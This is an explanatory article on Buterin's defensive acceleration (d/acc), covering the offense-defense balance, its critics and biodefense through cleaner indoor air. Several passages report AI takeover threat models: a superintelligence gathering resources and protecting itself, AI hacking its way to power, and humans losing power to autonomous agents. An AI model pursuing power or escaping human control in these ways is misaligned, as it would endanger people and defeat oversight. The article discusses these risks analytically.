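# Defensive acceleration (d/acc) and the role it gives to AI

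## Origins and aims of defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a program for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, secure software and air filters. Its supporters prefer protections that keep power widely distributed. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer and co-founder of Ethereum, proposed it in a November 2023 essay. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared database that thousands of computers maintain without a company in charge. Buterin worries about advanced AI throughout the essay, though most of the technologies he wants to speed up are not AI.

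### What Buterin was answering

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for new enthusiasm about technology and for using markets to build it. Buterin (2023) replied on 27 November with *My techno-optimism*, an essay of about 10,000 words. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, noted that Buterin endorsed much of the manifesto. Buterin pointed out that life expectancy rose so much over a century, in rich and poor countries alike, that the two world wars appear only as dips on the chart. He concluded that even a decade's delay in technology does great harm. He also thought the US drug regulator was far too slow to approve treatments.

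Unlike Andreessen, Buterin argued that profit-seeking alone will not pick out the best technologies. He used environmental examples as evidence. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels improved because decades of public concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund them. In his account, new technology often repairs the damage done by older technology, but only when people deliberately direct it to that end. Those repairs came years after the damage began, which would be too late if the damage left nobody alive to make them. Buterin thinks AI could do such damage.

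Buterin was also responding to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that had gained followers quickly during 2023. Its best-known voice was Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who posts as "Beff Jezos". Its supporters stress the enormous benefits of technological progress and want to bring them sooner. Buterin sympathized with many of their views, but not those on AI, and their enthusiasm for weapons made him uneasy. Such enthusiasm was easy in 2023, when American arms were helping to defend Ukraine, but he wrote that cheering military technology in general requires believing that the dominant power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future.

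The third provocation came that same month, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees threatened to quit en masse. Buterin granted that OpenAI's founders had meant the board to check reckless moves, but he wrote that in practice it "centralized power in an undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people". He saw the same fault in many plans to save the world, which give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that the group will use it well.

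Buterin's own polls on social media supported the same view. He asked whether people would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolized by a single group with a ten-year head start. The group varied between polls and included companies, governments and international bodies. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small and drawn from people who follow such accounts, so they are weak evidence of what the general public thinks, but Buterin emphasized how consistent the answers were.

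### Why he treats AI as unlike other technologies

Buterin regards AI as a new kind of mind that may overtake ours, so he places it in a much rarer class of change than the telephone, the printing press and the wheel, next to the moment when humans surpassed monkeys. People who call AI "just another technology" group it with those inventions, about which pessimists turned out to be wrong.

The worst outcome Buterin considered is extinction. A superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, would have reason to gather resources and protect itself whatever its final goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Humans live among those resources and might threaten the machine, and nobody knows how to give it a goal of protecting people that would hold up in situations its makers did not foresee. Buterin cited a 2022 survey in which machine-learning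 researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. He called the argument a speculative story with many steps, but said it deserved at least some worry because it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

Buterin does not think human survival alone would make a future with superintelligent AI a good one. When he asked people to name such a future that they would want to live in, they most often named the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain Banks. Humans there live in comfort for centuries while machines called Minds make every important decision, and Buterin regards these humans as pets.

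Buterin also fears what rulers could do with AI that obeys them. Past despots could not watch everyone, and they needed soldiers who might refuse an order. In 2023, OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin suspected that similar methods would let an elite of 500 people control a country by force. With robot armies, rulers would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse. He therefore rejects the most obvious answer to the danger of extinction, which is to put all advanced AI under one trusted authority.

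### The meanings of the "d"

In Buterin's usage, the "d" in d/acc stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Defense" draws on a distinction between technologies that make it easier to attack others and technologies that make it easier to resist. He defines attack broadly, as doing things against people's interests that they feel a need to react to. "Decentralization" and "democracy" concern who controls the protection. In his view, people should be able to defend themselves without depending on a large central body, and should share in the decisions that remain collective. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies relative to others, rather than speeding up everything.

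He connects these meanings through a political claim that free and decentralized government lasts more easily where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Protective technology can also replace coercion. If computers are secure, police have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive fast, the authorities have less reason to go after people who spread a disease. If people have good tools for blocking unwanted messages, they have less reason to fight over censorship. Buterin does not think this works everywhere, and he adds that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armor.

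The idea of favoring protective technologies is older than d/acc. In effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, it is called differential technology development, which Buterin says a 2022 paper by Oxford researchers explains well. He tells effective altruists that d/acc is a re-branding of their idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. A government system that watched every laboratory and every citizen might prevent engineered plagues, and someone who cared only about the ratio of protection to danger could favor it. D/acc's emphasis on liberal and democratic values gives its supporters a reason to reject such a system and look for protection that doesn't require surveillance. Buterin also wanted to give engineers something to do. He heard AI safety advocates mostly telling developers to stop, and e/acc telling them they were already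 heroes. He wanted to tell them to build, even for profit, but to be far more selective about what they build.

### A map of defenses

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He splits the physical half by scale. The large scale covers what people usually call defense, plus infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, and the small scale covers biology and perhaps, later, nanotechnology. He splits the digital half by how hard it is, in principle, to agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense protects against attacks that reasonable people agree are attacks, such as breaking into a digital wallet, while info defense deals with questions on which they often disagree, such as whether a political post is misleading.

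| Branch | Threats | Some of Buterin's examples from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, large scale | Missiles, nuclear war, broken supply chains | Missile shields, satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
| Physical, small scale (biology) | Natural and engineered pandemics | Cleaner indoor air, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks, open-source vaccines |
| Digital, attacker easy to identify (cyber) | Hacking, spam, control by central operators | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, blockchains, zero-knowledge proofs |
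| Digital, attacker in dispute (information) | Misinformation, scams | Community Notes, prediction markets, wallets that warn about fraud |

Three of these examples come up throughout the subject. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a person can prove she is a citizen of some country without showing which one. Community Notes is the system on the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the odds.

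Buterin places scams between cyber defense and information defense, since a scam is harder to define than a hack and easier to define than a misleading opinion. His priorities in physical defense are unusual for a writer on the subject. He thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated than missile shields, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast or radiation. He also admitted to stretching his categories in places. He included Pol.is, a program that finds points of agreement among people who otherwise disagree, as a case of accelerating democracy, although it doesn't protect anyone from an attacker.

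### Dropping one element at a time

Thirteen months later, Buterin (2025) tried to show in *d/acc* that the program needs all its parts. He removed defense, decentralization, and acceleration one at a time and described the philosophy that remained in each case.

Without defense, d/acc would be e/acc with many owners instead of a few. Buterin grants that this may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group one fears. But he argues that where attack is easier than defense, either people live with a constant risk of catastrophe or someone offers to protect them and stays in power permanently. He also thinks this approach has no good answer to the risk that humans as a whole lose power to AIs.

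Without decentralization, safety becomes the responsibility of a central authority. Buterin cites a thought experiment in which everyone wears a tag that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret in real time, and he considers secrecy in the food and vaccine industries a mild form of the same thing. He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. As evidence, he argues that research funded by major governments may have started the Covid pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that vaccine mandates provoked a lasting backlash. The origin of the virus remains in dispute. The other two examples show central bodies making serious mistakes, but not that decentralized decision-makers would have made fewer.

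Without acceleration, d/acc would become an attempt to slow technology or shrink the economy. Delay has the drawbacks that Buterin described in 2023. He also thinks it is unstable in any world that isn't totalitarian, because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He concedes that restraint has worked in some cases, such as European food rules and, so far, nuclear non-proliferation, but he does not believe it can work forever. Later in the same essay he considers a temporary cut in the computing power available for AI, so he rejects slowness only as a permanent policy.

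Buterin argues by elimination, giving reasons to dislike each two-part program. Those reasons do not establish that defense, decentralization and speed are always available together. If the best protection against some threat required a strong central operator, the test would give a reason to object to the operator but no rule for weighing that objection against the threat.

In the same essay, Buterin corrected a weakness of the original. Protection does not settle what people should do once they are safe, and he felt that his hopeful 2023 passages, about better collective decisions and humans working ever more closely with machines, had been disconnected from the argument for defense. So he added an axis to the map that runs from "survive" to "thrive", and claimed that in every branch the tools for one end are closely related to the tools for the other. Solar panels and batteries provide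 cheap clean power and also keep a town running when the grid fails. Zero-knowledge proofs protect privacy, which makes people more willing to share data with scientists. Other examples are conjecture. Buterin suggests, with the caveat "if true", that research on viruses that linger in the body after Covid might help against Alzheimer's disease and even aging.

### Narrow tools, general models and agents

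Buterin worries far more about general AI models than about narrow tools. A narrow tool does one kind of task, as AlphaFold does when it predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. A general model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, does many kinds, including drafting letters, translating and writing computer programs. The writer Robin Sloan makes the same distinction in a passage that Willison (2026) posted. Sloan notes that engineers trained AlphaFold and its predecessors for particular purposes, and that they trained language models for a purpose too, but the result turned out to be general.

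An agent is an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. A programmer might tell a coding agent to fix a fault, and it will read the files, change them, run the tests and try again until the tests pass. "Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks a system can do, while "agent" describes how much it does alone. The same general model can answer one question at a time, or work as an agent inside software that lets it keep acting. Buterin objects mainly to the autonomy and prefers AI that remains a tool under human control. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), when a developer described creating an agent, Buterin told the developer that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world.

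### Who uses the label

The Ethereum community took up d/acc first. On 14 November 2024, Buterin and three co-organizers held a day of talks on it at the Ethereum conference Devcon in Bangkok. Devcon's advance notice, *d/acc Discovery Day*, listed themes from every branch of the map, along with neurotechnology, longevity and "decentralized AI". The announced speakers included people from the prediction market Polymarket and from Community Notes. Buterin, Hanson and Dourado ended the day with a discussion, *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Buterin was pleased that specialists from distant fields took a real interest in one another's work, though as a co-organizer he was not a neutral judge.

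The organizers spelled out d/acc as "decentralized accelerationism", which omits defense. The term "decentralized AI" omits it too. Its advocates want many people to own and run AI, for instance through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or local models, which run on the user's own device. These arrangements spread control but do not by themselves make defending easier than attacking. Less than two months after the event, Buterin criticized many decentralized AI enthusiasts for paying too little attention to defense. He noted that some people who called themselves d/acc gave their focus as "OFFENSE".

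The term has continued to broaden. In the talk *d/acc-eth* at the same conference, Han Tuzun applied it to threats to Ethereum itself (Tuzun, 2024). Speakers at d/acc Day (2025) in Buenos Aires covered open chip design, privacy hardware, Long Covid, clean air, regenerative farming and an Android phone for Ethereum users. Others use the term more narrowly. Matt Clifford co-founded the startup incubator Entrepreneur First, which began a program influenced by the essay. In a remark that 80,000 Hours quoted, he endorsed defensive acceleration and explained it as "building better defensive technology", but did not mention who controls the result.

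In March 2026, Buterin debated Verdon on a podcast from a16z crypto, part of Andreessen's firm (*Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, 2026). The producers summed up e/acc as going faster and d/acc as accelerating carefully, "or risk losing control". They thus presented the disagreement as one about speed, whereas Buterin's essays mostly present it as one about which technologies to speed up. Earlier that month, Buterin had introduced the term "sanctuary technologies" in a post that Blockchain Commons called a manifesto. The term covers systems that help people stay safe and cooperate without taking away their freedom.

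## Judging whether a technology favors defense or offense

People can speed up protective technologies only if they can identify them. Buterin sorts technologies by their effect on the offense-defense balance, an idea that international relations scholars have long used to explain why wars break out. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines the balance as "the relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a critique that treats d/acc as the standard version of the idea, quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, but that future technology could conceivably shift it to defenders.

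### Measuring the balance

One way to measure "relative ease" is to compare what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Suppose a thief can break into a company's network for $10,000, and the company would have to spend $50,000 to keep the thief out. The ratio of defense to attack spending is 5, so offense has the advantage. Now suppose new software automatically closes the common security holes. The company's cost falls to $20,000, and the thief's rises to $40,000 because only uncommon holes are left. The ratio falls to 0.5, so the software favors defense.

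This ratio leaves out how many people can afford to attack. Suppose killing a million people costs $1 billion and preventing it costs the same. Only governments and a few very rich people could pay for the attack. If new technology cuts both costs to $100,000, the ratio is still 1, but millions of people could afford to attack and nobody knows which of them will try. The ratio also ignores motive. A thief gives up when the break-in costs more than the loot is worth, but someone who wants to kill as many people as possible does not.

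The balance can also depend on time. *The polarity problem*, which models conflict between superintelligent AIs, uses three quantities: how long the attacker takes to develop an attack, how long the defender takes to develop a defense, and how far the defender lags behind the attacker. Suppose an attack takes 60 days to prepare, the defense takes 20, and the defenders start 30 days late. The defense is ready on day 50, ten days before the attack. Now suppose AI makes both sides ten times faster, but officials still need 30 days to notice the threat and agree to act. The attack is ready on day 6 and the defense on day 32. The defender loses even though both sides sped up equally, so shortening the delay may help more than developing the defense faster.

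Buterin sorts technologies by judgment and example rather than by calculation. His definition of attack is so broad that some of the acts it covers have no clear point of success. For example, it is much harder to tell when a misleading post has succeeded than when a hacker has broken in.

### Does easy defense support free government?

Buterin's claim that free government lasts more easily where defense is easy rests on four steps:

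1. Where attack is hard, a small community can survive beside a stronger neighbor.
2. A community that does not fear conquest has less need for a strong ruler and a large army.
3. People with less need for a strong ruler tend to govern themselves more freely.
4. Technology can make attack hard, as mountains and seas do.

His main example is Switzerland, which gives much of its power to its provinces and settles major questions by referendum. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said its mountains protected it during the roughly four years when Nazi-held territory surrounded it. He also cites Zomia, a highland region running from Vietnam to India whose peoples long stayed outside any state. For islands, he relies on the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts land powers with sea powers, which tend toward trade and openness. His example of the opposite is the Eurasian steppe, open grassland where,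 as he put it, people had to conquer or be conquered.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and that shifts in the balance between offense and defense greatly affect the risk of war. This supports the claim that defense makes countries safer, but it does not show that safe countries become free.

Zomia is weaker evidence for that than it looks. P2P Foundation's *Zomia* quotes the anthropologist James C. Scott, who made the region famous, describing its peoples as "runaway, fugitive, maroon communities" who had spent two thousand years escaping the states in the valleys. If he is right, the mountains sheltered people who already wanted to live without rulers. *Zomias Everywhere*, published by the anarchist think tank C4SS, reports a similar account by the nineteenth-century anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who thought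 runaway serfs had settled in Switzerland because it was expensive to govern. Easy defense would then give people who want freedom a valuable refuge, but it would not make people who are content under a strong ruler want to be rid of him.

Security against foreigners does not protect people from their own rulers, and it makes dictatorships safer too. *Fireside Friday, February 4, 2022* (2022), a post on the history blog ACOUP, argues that most societies have had few qualms about telling individuals how to live, and that the modern liberal state leaves them room because people deliberately limited its powers. Buterin named the British Empire as a sea power that valued freedom, but Britain also used the sea that protected it to send armies to the countries it conquered.

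Castles are the hardest case for the argument because they were excellent defenses that belonged to feudal lords. A lord with strong walls could defy his king, but he could also rule the surrounding peasants, who had no walls of their own. Buterin raised this example in January 2025, writing that he wanted defense that resembles Switzerland or Zomia more than the lords and castles of the Middle Ages. The difference is who controls the defenses. Medieval towns also built fortifications, and the C4SS essay describes them using those walls in revolts against lords. Castles also did not create feudal rule by themselves. According to ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, July 12, 2024* (2024), kings could once dismiss the counts who ran their territories, and those titles became hereditary only in the ninth and tenth centuries.

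The castles show that the offense-defense balance alone cannot support the political argument. The argument also depends on whether ordinary people can own and run the protection, which is why d/acc needs its commitment to decentralization. Buterin has since written about that question in a separate essay, "Balance of Power", dated 30 December 2025. The essay recommends spreading technology widely to keep anyone from gaining too much power, according to CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration*.

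A shift toward defense may not always make the world better. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how many arms to buy and whether to attack. States fare best when defense has a strong advantage, because a small stock of arms is enough to deter attack. They fare worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to keep the peace and any war is large. When offense has an extreme advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and do little damage. A technology that moved states from an extreme to a moderate offensive advantage would therefore leave them worse off in the model. This result depends on wars doing little damage when attack is easy, so it is no reason to worry less about nuclear weapons or engineered plagues.

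### Technologies that fall on both sides

Buterin concedes that some technologies fit both categories. He classes nuclear weapons as favoring offense and nuclear power as neutral, though good for human flourishing. He also accepts that a technology may play different roles over different time horizons. He compares "defense" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they disagree about whether high taxes reduce or increase freedom. He thinks unclear cases are a reason to understand the principle better and do not refute it.

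Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks the difficulty is not limited to borderline cases. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he points out that many countries with nuclear weapons described them as defensive. He also rejects the rule that a technology is offensive if a group can use it to kill people and defensive if a group can use it to save them, because a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, and nobody would call the vaccine offensive. Nielsen concludes that most technologies have both kinds of use. He finds it often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, although people who spread false information often sincerely believe they are helping.

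Measuring a technology's effect, rather than asking what it could do, answers part of Nielsen's objection. A vaccine may make a disease much easier to stop while giving an attacker almost no help. Such a vaccine favors defense even though someone could withhold it. This approach does not help when nobody can yet estimate the effects.

An estimate of whether a technology favors defense or offense can go out of date. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that in biology both offense and defense advance in sudden steps. Sewage tests that look for the genetic sequence of Covid would also catch a slightly altered version, but they could miss an entirely new virus. Cleaner air would then favor defense again, and hostile nanotechnology could undo that gain. He distrusts weapons work partly because weapons designed for one war can similarly end up in a very different one.

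Rob Wiblin, who conducted that interview, proposed as a rule of thumb that defense may do well when machines attack machines, because a program's owner can repair any weakness that a search uncovers. He thought offense may do well when machines attack people, because nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a weakness. Buterin replied that machines should stand between people and threats, as a digital wallet does when it warns its owner about a suspicious payment. Wiblin conceded that air purifiers might do something similar for disease. On this view, a technology favors defense when it shifts attacks from targets people cannot change, such as the body, to ones they can.

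Whether control of a technology is centralized or decentralized is no easier to judge. Nielsen notes that his web browser is open source, so in principle he can change it, but in practice he uses what its makers give him. Only a tiny share of people have the skill to change such software, and fewer still have the time. Similarly, a household can run solar panels, but only a large industry can make them. A technology may therefore look decentralized to its users while depending on a few producers.

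### Whether strength in one area makes up for weakness in another

If people could classify every technology correctly and found that some favor offense, d/acc would still work as long as the protective ones made up for them. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work in cryptography, doubted this in a response that Wiblin put to Buterin. Dai expects AI to speed up research in every direction and thinks a single line of research that favors attackers might be enough to cause extinction. Buterin answered that defense-dominant areas can compensate for offense-dominant ones and have often done so. He said that cannons made castles useless, but that it is not clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

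A reader of the interview objected that secure computers do nothing against a biological weapon and that vaccines do nothing against hackers. The reader also thought that physical warfare today hugely favors offense if nuclear weapons are included. Buterin's example of cannons and castles does not answer the objection, because both technologies belong to the same kind of warfare.

A strong defense can make up for a weak one only if the attacker has to get past both. If three defenses stop 99 percent, 99 percent and 50 percent of attempts, an attacker who has to get past all three succeeds 1 time in 20,000 (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5). If each defense guards a separate route to the same result, the attacker can take the weakest route and succeed half the time. Buterin's strongest case involves a defense the attacker has to get past. He argues that fixing computer security would cripple every scenario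 in which a superintelligent AI has to hack its way to power. But secure computers would not stop a person who can make a pathogen without hacking anything.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* objects to d/acc's reliance on decentralization. It accepts that some fields, such as cryptography, have good defenses that everyone can use, but argues that d/acc needs such defenses against every future weapon. One cheap weapon capable of ending civilization would defeat the plan, and spreading powerful AI so that people could defend themselves would then help anyone who wanted to build that weapon. The post gives misaligned superintelligence and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life) as possible examples.

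Nielsen shares this worry but starts from a more hopeful view. He observes that people have usually responded seriously to serious threats, as they did when the ozone layer thinned, and he reads d/acc as a plan to strengthen that habit. But he fears there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that would threaten civilization and be trivially easy to make for anyone who knew how. Nobody could govern such a technology once the knowledge was out. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the main long-term problem of how to avoid discovering them.

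Buterin does not claim to have ruled this out. He thinks the end state may be fairly good for defenders, but that rapid jumps in technology during the transition tempt people to see what they can take by force. He told Wiblin that some specific sectors might have to slow down over the following decade.

### How the balance moves as both sides invest

The balance between offense and defense can also change as both sides invest more in the same technology. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this with contest success functions, which take the investments of attacker and defender and return the likely outcome, such as the attacker's chance of winning. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favored offense when investment was low and defense when it was high. Garfinkel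 and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

A toy version of the software case shows why this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. Each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender repairs whatever it finds before the attack. The attacker needs to find one flaw that the defender missed. The chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*) for a single flaw, and 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰ for at least one of the ten.

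| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At the top of the table, neither side finds many flaws, so the attacker usually has none to use. In the middle, the attacker finds several, including some the defender has missed. At the bottom, the defender has repaired almost all of them. Ground war is similar. A small defending army cannot cover a long border, so an invader can attack through the gaps, while a very large army leaves no gaps.

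This means that the same tool can favor offense this year and defense several years later, with no change in its design. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that their result may help people understand uses of AI that mostly scale up what people already do. AI that searches code for flaws is an obvious candidate, though it is disputed whether software will reach the bottom rows.

The toy model also supports the "differential" part of d/acc. If the defender finds 90 percent of the flaws while the attacker finds only 50 percent, the attacker's chance of success falls from 94 percent to about 40 percent. Giving defenders better tools early could therefore protect them during the dangerous middle stage. But the model assumes that the defender can repair every flaw it finds, which is not true when machines are too old to update. Garfinkel and Dafoe also did not model epidemics, so their pattern may not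 hold there.

### What the historical record shows

In theory, the balance between offense and defense can swing widely. Two weeks after Buterin's essay, Tabarrok (2023) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that it seldom has. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over. American military spending on cybersecurity grew about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considers roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the share of it that moved online. The cost of reading a human genome fell by six orders of magnitude without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

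Tabarrok's longest series gives the worldwide death rate from war from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses in 1640 to tanks and bombers in 1940. He tentatively suggests that this is because attackers must also defend. An invading country must hold the territory it takes, and hackers must protect their own systems, so a technology that helps attack or defense may not give anyone a lasting advantage. He accepts that future technology might cross a threshold that breaks this pattern, or that AI might be different, but he wants strong evidence before believing it.

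However, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance because they also depend on politics, medicine and whether leaders choose to fight. Easy conquest could even mean fewer deaths if the victims surrendered. The reply agrees that the missing trend is interesting, but notes that Tabarrok's chart uses a logarithmic scale, which makes enormous differences between years look small. Readers of his original post pointed to technologies that clearly shifted the balance in battle, including castles, machine guns, barbed wire and tanks.

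The record is also uninformative about weapons that nobody has used. Only a handful of governments have been able to build nuclear weapons, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence about what would happen if thousands of people could build something equally destructive. Tabarrok's explanation also fails for such people because, unlike a state with territory to defend, a lone killer who releases a virus has nothing to protect.

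The evidence is more useful for ordinary harms. It suggests that people who predict a collapse of defense whenever attack gets cheaper underestimate how much defenders will respond. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares such predictions to the fear, which peaked in the early 2000s, that the world would run out of oil. Tabarrok's evidence is also awkward for d/acc, because if two centuries of industrial technology barely moved the balance, choosing technologies with care may not change it much either. Buterin could reply that the balance held only because people kept building defenses on purpose, but a flat trend doesn't show whether they did.

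### Keeping builders to the criteria

A reliable way of sorting technologies is useful only if builders act on the results. Buterin places much of his hope in culture, and told Wiblin that ideas can directly motivate what people want to build, without first changing the law. A reader who replied to his 2025 essay doubted that this could last. The plan needs people who, even in the year 2200, build only what meets the criteria and give social approval to others who do the same. Religions and democracy have lasted for centuries, but such continuity is rare. The reader thought incentives shape culture more than culture resists incentives, and wanted to give future generations a reason to build defenses rather than an instruction.

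Buterin told Wiblin that when he praises a goal in a blog post, people in the Ethereum community tend to describe whatever they were already doing as serving that goal. He estimated that about 10 percent of the effect is a change in behavior and 90 percent is a change in description. Companies racing to build powerful AI could likewise call their own version the defensive one. Buterin agreed that good slogans need "teeth of some kind", but said this is true of any ideology.

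D/acc needs people both to reward benefits and to respond to harms, and an experiment in Buterin's own community suggests why the second is hard without a central authority. Gitcoin Grants distributes money to projects through quadratic funding, a formula that favors projects with many supporters over those with a few rich ones. After some participants complained about payments to social media influencers, Buterin proposed that people should also be able to pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to respond to harms fairly than to reward benefits, and that even democratic organizations often leave decisions about harms to a central board.

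Nielsen objects that d/acc is largely an appeal to values, while safety is a public good that markets undersupply because its makers cannot charge everyone who benefits. The companies that made the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value the vaccines created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. He asked how Buterin would change the market and found no answer in Buterin's essay.

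## Biodefense: clean air, early detection and fast vaccines

Disease is one of the few threats in d/acc where researchers can test a proposed defense by counting infections. In January 2025, Buterin described the defense he hopes for in a story set in 2042, when a new virus may have reached a city. A day after laboratories read its genetic sequence, people can download an update that lets a pocket device detect the virus in a single breath or in 15 minutes of indoor air. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary medical equipment are expected within weeks. At first, most people do nothing and rely on filtered air. Later, about 60 percent wear a mask if the device beeps and stay home after a positive test, and two months later the virus is gone.

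R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks once the actual number falls below 1, and several weak measures can achieve this together when none could alone. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimated that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3 and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, within his range of 10 to 20. He claimed this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

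### How cleaner air prevents infection

An infected person breathes out tiny particles that drift through a room. Ventilation replaces the air, filters trap the particles, and ultraviolet light disables the germs inside them. Engineers compare these methods in equivalent air changes per hour. A device that adds six equivalent air changes per hour removes or disables germs as fast as six roomfuls of clean air each hour would.

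In a well-mixed room, the concentration of germs settles at a level proportional to the rate people breathe them out and inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour. A stuffy room with 2 air changes per hour needs 6 more to cut the concentration to a quarter. A room that already has 5 needs 15 more for the same reduction, so the same device does more good in the stuffy room.

Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025), in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, reviewed the options for defending against deliberately made pathogens. They favor cleaning indoor air because it works on unidentified germs and can run before anyone notices an outbreak. It also doesn't reveal to an attacker which diseases the authorities fear most. Constant masking has the same advantages, but few people would keep it up for years without a visible threat.

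The methods differ greatly in strength and cost:

- **Ventilation** can be very strong. In eight hospitals, opening the windows and doors gave a median of 28 air changes per hour, more than twice the usual 12 in high-risk hospital rooms. In most climates, heating or cooling that much outdoor air is expensive.
- **Filters in a building's air ducts** are easy to upgrade, but many fans are too weak to push air through dense filters. In a simulation that Lerner and colleagues cite, better filters cut the risk of catching measles in schools by only 28 to 33 percent.
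- **Portable HEPA filters**, which trap at least 99.97 percent of the particles that are hardest to catch, can give a small room 10 air changes per hour. People can tape furnace filters to a household fan for under $100 and match many commercial units. This fits d/acc well, since nobody needs permission or a central supplier.
- **Upper-room ultraviolet lamps** shine across the space above people's heads. One study found them nearly ten times cheaper per air change than ventilation or portable filters, but they need high ceilings.
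- **Far-UVC lamps** use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they can shine on the air between people. Lerner and colleagues consider the evidence on far-UVC strong but still see open questions about long-term safety and effectiveness.

### What trials of cleaner air have measured

In the largest trial of air filters in care homes, Alastair Hay and colleagues randomly assigned 91 English homes to run portable HEPA filters for one winter or to do without. Residents in both groups caught respiratory infections at similar rates, according to the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* (2026).

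Critics replied that the filters had hardly run. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* (2026), Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech each estimated that the filters changed the air once or twice an hour, while American health authorities recommend five changes. The researchers counted a home as compliant if it ran the filters 20 percent of the time, and staff mostly chose the lowest setting because of the noise. One resident kept switching off the nearest filter to save electricity. The trial is therefore weak evidence about powerful filters that run all day, but better evidence about what happens when busy care homes must look after filters.

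Ultraviolet lamps need less cooperation. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of conventional ultraviolet devices in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The researchers switched the devices on and off in six-week periods over two years. Infections were 9 percent lower with the devices on, a difference that chance could explain. A later analysis of the trend over the whole study found a statistically significant reduction of 12 percent. Bedrooms were left untreated, so residents could still catch infections there.

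In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) compared ten ordinary Danish care homes with one that had far-UVC lamps in its common rooms and another that also had them in residents' bedrooms. Infections treated in hospital were 88 percent lower in the home with fewer lamps, but only 31 percent lower in the home with more, and chance could explain the smaller reduction. The researchers did not assign homes at random, and with only one home in each lamp group, they could not separate the effect of the lamps from other differences, such as daily cleaning of the common rooms in the home that did best. They also counted urinary infections, which cleaner air would do little to prevent. The paper lists the lamps' manufacturer among its authors' affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

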